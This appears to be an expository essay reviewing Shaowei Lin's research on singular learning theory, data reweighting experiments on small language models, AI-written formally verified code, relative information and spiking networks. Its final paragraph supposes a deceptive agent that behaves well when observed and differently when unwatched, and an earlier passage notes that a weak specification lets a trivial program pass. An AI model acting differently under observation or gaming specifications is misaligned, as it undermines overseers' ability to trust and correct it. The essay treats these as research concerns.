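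They still disagreed about the explanation. Skalse's is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's parameter space, and that training resembles drawing at random from the parameters that fit. Foré replied in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that this is also learning theory for singular models, and that researchers could study how it relates to λ. This seems right, and it means that part of the dispute is about terminology. But it doesn't restore the inference from low λ to good behaviour.

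Skalse also complained that the theory describes the limit of infinite data, where classical results already explain generalisation. A later critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, develops this objection. In the worst case, the number of examples needed before Watanabe's formula applies grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. A slight mismatch between the network and its task can also remove the exact singularity, as in a network that learns addition on a clock face. For that network, the leading complexity term is correctly predicted by a different approximation, which treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one distribution. The coefficient it gives is irrational, whereas λ must be rational. Lin had an answer to the mismatch problem for the hidden-colour coin, where data close to the singular point behave much as if they were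 on it. But that coin has two parameters, and his calculation doesn't show that the same holds for a network with millions.

### Experiments on language models

The critique nevertheless praises the experiments that Timaeus has run, on the grounds that they remain informative even if the singular limit is out of reach. The closest to the hope in Lin's announcement is the one by Wang and Murfet. They measure a *susceptibility*, which is how much the expected loss associated with one part of a network changes when a training example gets slightly more weight. Collecting these numbers in a matrix χ gives

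change in structure = χ × change in data

A generalised inverse of χ then turns a desired change in structure into a recipe for reweighting the data.

In a language model with three million parameters, they used this method to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit, a mechanism that continues patterns seen earlier in the text. They also trained small networks to classify strings of brackets. A network can classify the training data perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by only checking that there are equal numbers of each kind. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the learning coefficient of one solution relative to the other, and found that these were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of each bracket. Changing the data accordingly shifted the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

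This is a small version of a real alignment problem, in which two systems behave identically in training but differently afterwards. The approach worked on a task where the researchers already knew both algorithms. It also relies on ordinary training finding the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and present their results as further evidence for it.

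There is some evidence about larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses susceptibilities to cluster the patterns that a language model with 14 million parameters responds to, and the clusters stay coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a harder test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first altered parts of the model Pythia-1B to find which components it uses to match brackets. Then they measured the geometry around all 144 of its components at 154 points in training and checked whether the two methods agreed.

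The agreement was partial. Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, but largely because both followed a trend shared across the model. Curvature is also a quantity from classical statistics, so this correlation gives little support to the singular part of the theory. A measure closer to λ did pick out individual components, but it did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampler, with standard settings, moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to prevent this produce an estimate that reflects only the prior.

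These experiments make the 2023 hope more plausible than it was when Lin announced the summit, at least for small networks. They are not his work and don't use his algebra.

### Proofs about software

Lin's own route to safety was different, as the summit slides already showed. In a timeline of his interests, he put the slogan "Inference without alignment is broke or brute" beside AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016. The next entry is program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which he labels "inference with alignment" in his list of projects. He doesn't define these phrases on the slides, but the abstract of a talk he gave in 2017 may help explain them. In it, Lin argued that the crux of machine reasoning is to separate intents formally from implementations, and that neural networks could learn to understand the intents and compile them into implementations.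 "Alignment" in the slogan could mean that a program does what somebody asked for, which is narrower than the usual sense in AI safety.

SCAI's *Shaowei Lin* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference, mentions his belief in making machine intelligence safer. By 2024 he was proposing to use AI to make critical software more secure. Attackers exploit mistakes in the software that runs power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Programmers normally look for these mistakes by testing, which covers only the cases they try. In *formal verification*, they write a mathematical specification of what the program should do and prove that the program meets it for every allowed input, and a computer checks the proof. Lin says that this has historically cost too much for all but the simplest or most critical subsystems. He argues that AI that writes the code and the proofs could make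 it widespread in "years not decades" and shift the advantage from attackers to defenders.

He worked on a roadmap for this with Atlas Computing, a non-profit, and presented it in three talks between May and September 2024. One theme was that software should be correct by construction. A language model usually writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and somebody checks it afterwards. Lin prefers to start with the goal. For example, a person asks for a sorting program, and the machine breaks the task into smaller ones using known strategies such as divide and conquer. Each smaller task has its own specification, so the proof grows along with the program. The last talk, *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, was about people building specifications, programs and proofs together.

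Lin then co-wrote *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025) with Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg, Max Tegmark and others. They use "vericoding" to mean generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a loose description in English. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a verification language that automates much of the proof search, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. Adding a description in plain English made no significant difference. These scores are for 2025 models, and AI has become far better at formal proof since then.

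As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it, so the specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Such an omission is much harder to spot in a specification for a power station's controls, which also has to make assumptions about the hardware and the people using it. If an AI writes the specification too, somebody still has to decide whether it describes what they want. Lin's emphasis on writing specifications collaboratively at least addresses the right difficulty.

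The proposal is attractive for alignment because people don't have to understand or trust the AI that wrote the program, as long as they trust the specification and the proof checker. It therefore doesn't need the progress on reading networks that Lin called for in 2023. But it covers only tasks whose success people can define mathematically, which includes sorting but not giving honest advice.

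## Relative information, spiking networks and action

Relative information links Lin's work on singular learning theory to most of his later work. In *Motivic information, path integrals and spiking networks*, Lin (2020) outlined twelve blog posts that would rebuild information theory around this quantity and then use it to train spiking networks. He finished the series in June 2021 and has drawn on it in his talks since.

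Most introductions to information theory start from entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a single distribution. Lin, whose mantra is "Information is relative!", starts from relative information because entropy often isn't well defined and is a special case of relative information. For example, if the result of a fair coin toss is written down twice, the true pair is heads-heads or tails-tails with probability 1/2 each, while a model that treats the two entries as independent tosses gives all four pairs probability 1/4. The relative information from the true distribution to the model is log 2, which is the coin's entropy. This comparison fails for a continuous quantity because two independent draws almost never agree exactly, but relative information between two densities is usually still well defined.

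### Dual numbers

The property Lin uses most is the *chain rule*:

I(Y, X) = I(Y | X) + I(X)

A model's total error about a pair of variables, X and Y, is its error about X plus its average remaining error about Y once X is known. The proof takes two lines, because the probability of the pair is the probability of X times the probability of Y given X, and the logarithm turns products into sums.

Suppose a coin is fair and the model gives heads probability 3/4. The relative information is ½ log(2/3) + ½ log 2, or 0.144 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For two independent copies of the coin, with the same model for each, it doubles to 0.288 nats.

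Lin and the mathematician Christopher Hillar write such facts as arithmetic with *dual numbers*. These have the form a + bε, where ε is not zero but ε² is. The number a records the total measure, which is 1 for a probability distribution, and b records the relative information. The coin becomes 1 + 0.144ε, and two independent copies are its square:

(1 + 0.144ε)² = 1 + 0.288ε

The ε² term vanishes. Adding the two dual numbers instead gives 2 + 0.288ε, which describes the two coins' outcomes as separate sets with a total measure of 2. The chain rule is a third operation, which adds the b's and leaves a unchanged.

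In *Relative Information and the Dual Numbers* (2023), Lin stated as a theorem that this translation respects all three operations for measures on finite sets. In 2025, under the same title, Lin extended the theorem to general spaces with finite total measure. In category theory, a translation of this kind is called a *functor*. Lin proves the theorem by checking the rules for sums, products and chains one at a time, so it mainly organises facts that were already known. Older work by Baez, Fritz and others, which Lin cites, gives a stronger reason to treat relative information as basic. Under conditions such as continuity, the only measures of error that obey the chain and sum rules are multiples of relative information, and the product rule then follows.

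At the 2023 summit, Lin proposed that relative information is a *cocycle* in Hochschild cohomology, an algebraic theory whose first level concerns maps that obey the product rule of calculus, d(fg) = f dg + g df. Higher levels might contain generalisations of relative information, and Lin asked what these are and whether state densities and zeta functions also fit into the theory. In *All you need is relative information*, he states the claim without qualification on one slide but labels it a conjecture on a later one. It apparently remained a conjecture. In the abstract of *Singular Learning, Relative Information and the Dual Numbers*, an October 2024 talk, Lin offers to discuss the connection with cohomology "if time permits". His January 2025 slides mention cohomology only as a direction for generalising relative information and give no proof.

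### Learning what to remember

The chain rule is more immediately useful for data that arrive in sequence. If a lamp repeats the pattern on, on, off, someone who sees only its present state can at best give even odds on what follows "on". Their loss is log 2 on two steps out of three, an average of 0.46 nats per step. Remembering one earlier state as well reduces the loss to zero. Lin asks how a system can learn what to remember.

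In his September 2021 talk, also called *All you need is relative information*, he separates an environment X, which the learner can't change, from a memory Z, which it can. A process q writes the memory, choosing its next state at random from probabilities that depend on the current memory and observation. A model p predicts the next memory and the next observation. The objective is the relative information between them per unit of time, over a long run:

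lim (1/T) I(X₁…X_T, Z₁…Z_T) as T → ∞

By the chain rule, this total equals the error about the environment plus a nonnegative term for the memory. Lowering the total therefore lowers an upper bound on that error.

If q could depend on the entire sequence, including the future, the best achievable value would be I_free, the model's lowest error on the environment alone. Restricting q to past observations raises the best value to I_online, and restricting it further, to the latest memory and observation, raises it to I_mem. Lin calls I_online − I_free the cost of online learning and I_mem − I_online the cost of limited memory. He adds a cost of limited sensing for a learner that sees only part of the environment. In his summit slides, each restriction makes the best value strictly worse, but a cost can be zero. For example, if the observations are independent coin tosses, there is nothing worth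 remembering. Lin defines this trade-off but gives no numerical examples of it.

The learner adjusts p and q together after every observation. For the model, it takes an ordinary step towards higher likelihood:

parameters of p ← parameters of p + η · ∇ log p(new memory, new observation | old ones)

Here η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The memory process is harder to train, because a change in how it writes affects which memories turn up long afterwards. Lin's rule keeps a running *trace*, the sum of the gradients of log q for past writes, which points towards parameters that would have made those writes more likely. It multiplies this by the *surprise*:

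surprise = log [ q(new memory, new observation | old ones) / p(new memory, new observation | old ones) ]

parameters of q ← parameters of q − η · trace · surprise

When high surprise follows a series of writes, the minus sign makes similar writes less likely in future. This is a *policy gradient*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, except that the actions are changes to the learner's own memory. Lin describes it in his slides as reinforcement learning with "surprise as reward", though the minus sign means that the reward is negative surprise.

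Calculating the surprise exactly would require the true probability of the new observation, which the learner doesn't know. In *Biased stochastic approximation with mutable processes* (2021), Lin shows that any estimate works if it doesn't depend on the memory or the parameters. The memory can't influence the environment, so errors in the estimate average out.

Lin also splits the objective into two parts. The first, which he calls exploitation, is small when q writes what the model would have written. The second, which he calls exploration, is small when the memory helps the model predict the next observation. The two can conflict early in training, because a bad model is a poor guide to what is worth remembering. Lin therefore gives p and q separate parameters and warns against forcing them to match from the start.

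In *Convergence of biased stochastic approximation* (2021), Lin proves that the rule converges, building on a theorem by Karimi and colleagues from *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme* (2019). Their theorem allows updates that are biased at any given moment and correct only on average over the long run. Lin assumes that the environment and the memory are Markov processes with stable long-run distributions, that the objective is smooth, that errors in the updates are bounded, and that the step size shrinks like 1/√n, along with technical conditions on how errors accumulate. Under these assumptions, he bounds the expected squared slope of the objective at a random stopping time. The learner should therefore end up somewhere nearly flat, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it has found a good memory, because such a point is at best a local minimum and could be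 a saddle point.

The assumption of bounded errors is stronger than it looks, because each new term in the trace has mean zero, so the trace wanders like a random walk and has no fixed bound. By September 2021, Lin had stated in his slides that convergence requires a discount, which shrinks the old trace by a constant factor at every step. The discount keeps the trace under control, but the average update is no longer exactly the gradient. The distortion is worst when a memory becomes useful only long after the learner writes it.

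A changing environment also makes learning difficult. Lin explains in *Process learning with relative information* that if the environment's statistics are not stable, an update that reduces the newest error may increase earlier errors by more.

### Spiking networks

Lin began working on spiking networks with Hillar in 2012. Part of their appeal is that they can save energy, because their neurons communicate only when they fire. In *Online Learning for Spiking Neural Networks with Relative Information Rate* (2023), Lin compares the brain's 20 watts with the estimated 55 gigawatt-hours used to train GPT-4. That much energy would run a brain for about 310,000 years. Lin's slide gives the figure as more than six million years, which would be correct if the brain used one watt.

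In the model from this talk, each synapse counts the spikes it has delivered since the receiving neuron last fired. The weighted sum of these counts sets the neuron's potential, and its firing rate rises exponentially with the potential. In continuous time, the update for p increases a synapse's weight in proportion to its count when the receiving neuron fires. The rest of the time, the weight falls in proportion to the count times the firing rate the model predicts. If the neuron fires more often than predicted when the count is high, the weight rises overall until the predicted rate matches the actual one.

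Everything in that rule is available at the synapse. But the memory process q uses a second set of synapses between the same neurons, and each of these needs the surprise as well as its own trace. Between spikes, the surprise is a sum over the whole network, so something would have to broadcast it to those synapses.

Lin reports no simulations of this rule in the slides. The experiments come from an earlier paper, *Biologically Plausible Sequence Learning with Spiking Neural Networks* (2020), in which Liu, Chotibut and colleagues, including Hillar and Lin, trained networks without hidden memory. The data specify the state of every neuron in these networks, so the training problem is convex and poor local minima are not an issue.

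They generated 100,000 samples from a network of 10 neurons and trained a second network on them, which recovered the first network's weights with an average error of 0.03. A network of eight neurons learned a repeating sequence of 16 states, and with the noise turned off it reached that cycle from all 256 possible starting states. Networks of four neurons stored two separate cycles, and moderate noise made them switch between the two. These networks are very small, though the team also trained the model on sequences of pictures and on recordings of real neurons.

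Liu and colleagues also showed that their model reproduces *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP), in which a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. In the model, a neuron that fires becomes refractory, or unable to fire again, for a random time. The weight increases if the receiver fires while the sender is still refractory, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the delay between the two spikes. If the receiver fires first, the weight decreases if the receiver recovers while the sender is refractory, and the chance of that also falls exponentially with the delay. Experimenters see the same pair of exponential curves.

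The theorem assumes a single pair of neurons that fire only when an experimenter stimulates them, fixed biases, a small learning rate, and refractory periods that are short on average. Simulations with 10 trials at each delay and 60 spikes per trial reproduced the curves. The simulations used a learning rate of 0.05 for the changes at spikes and 0.001 for the decay between them, whereas the theorem uses the same rate for both.

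The connection is looser for the later model with memory. The abstract of the December 2023 talk describes STDP as a consequence of the algorithm, but the slides call this a conjecture. Lin suggests in the slides that learning comes from gradual decay and an increase after each spike, and that the dependence on timing is a by-product.

Lin also became more cautious about his other suggestions about the brain. In June 2023 he told the summit that the theory explains the "triplet rule", a refinement of STDP that involves three spikes, and that surprise seems to explain how dopamine regulates learning. By December he presented both as conjectures. The comparison with dopamine is natural, since the learning rule needs a signal that reaches every synapse, but it yields no testable quantitative prediction. In June Lin also suggested that the discounted trace explains refractoriness, but in December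 he proposed that a decay in the spike counts might explain both refractoriness and the discount.

### Actions that arrive at a rate

The learner so far can change its memory but not its surroundings, so He and Lin add actions that affect the environment. In an *action-driven process*, each available action has its own random clock, whose rate depends on the current state. The first clock to ring determines the action, which triggers a jump to a new state. One example is a spiking network, in which each neuron's spike is an action, so no central component has to choose which neuron fires next.

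To connect this with reinforcement learning, He and Lin compare two such processes. In the model process p, an action with reward r arrives at rate e^r, so better-rewarded actions tend to arrive sooner. In the process q, which they call the true distribution, actions arrive at a fixed rate ρ and a policy π selects each one. The environment responds to actions the same way in both processes, so its contribution to the relative information cancels. The agent therefore gains nothing by seeking out predictable surroundings for their own sake.

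For one state, writing Λ for the sum of e^r over the actions, the relative information is

I = −(expected reward + entropy of π) + Λ/ρ + log ρ − 1

The bracket is the objective of *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which rewards an agent for varying its choices as well as for earning reward. Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0. Their clocks run at rates 2.72 and 1, so the better action's clock rings first with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The best policy chooses that action with the same probability. Its expected reward is 0.73 and its entropy is 0.58, for a total of 1.31. Always taking the better action would score only 1, because the entropy would be zero.

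With one state, Λ/ρ is a constant and the policy above is optimal at any ρ. With several states, the policy affects which ones the agent visits, and this term penalises states where Λ is large, which tend to be the rewarding ones. Suppose an agent can go to a state whose only action has reward 3 or to one whose only action has reward 0. Under maximum-entropy learning, the first state's value is higher by 3. When minimising relative information, the difference is 3 − 19.1/ρ. This is 2.8 at ρ = 100 but −0.8 at ρ = 5, where the agent should choose the state with no reward.

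The abstract calls the two problems "equivalent", and this wording remains in a September 2026 revision. The derivation more accurately describes them as approximately the same for sufficiently large ρ. The required ρ rises steeply with the rewards. If every reward increases by 3, ρ must be about 20 times larger to keep the extra term as small as before.

The construction simplifies an existing approach. Earlier work that treats control as inference introduces an artificial variable to record whether each action was "optimal". He and Lin don't need this variable because the reward enters through the timing. They leave learning algorithms for spiking networks to future work.

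This account of agency models how a system selects actions when somebody has already specified the rewards. It doesn't explain where goals come from, whether they stay the same as a system learns, or what it would mean for them to be good. It also has no theory of deception, although it can easily represent a deceptive agent. If the state includes whether anyone is watching and the reward depends on it, the agent would behave well when observed and differently otherwise. Its reward would be mathematically no different from any other.
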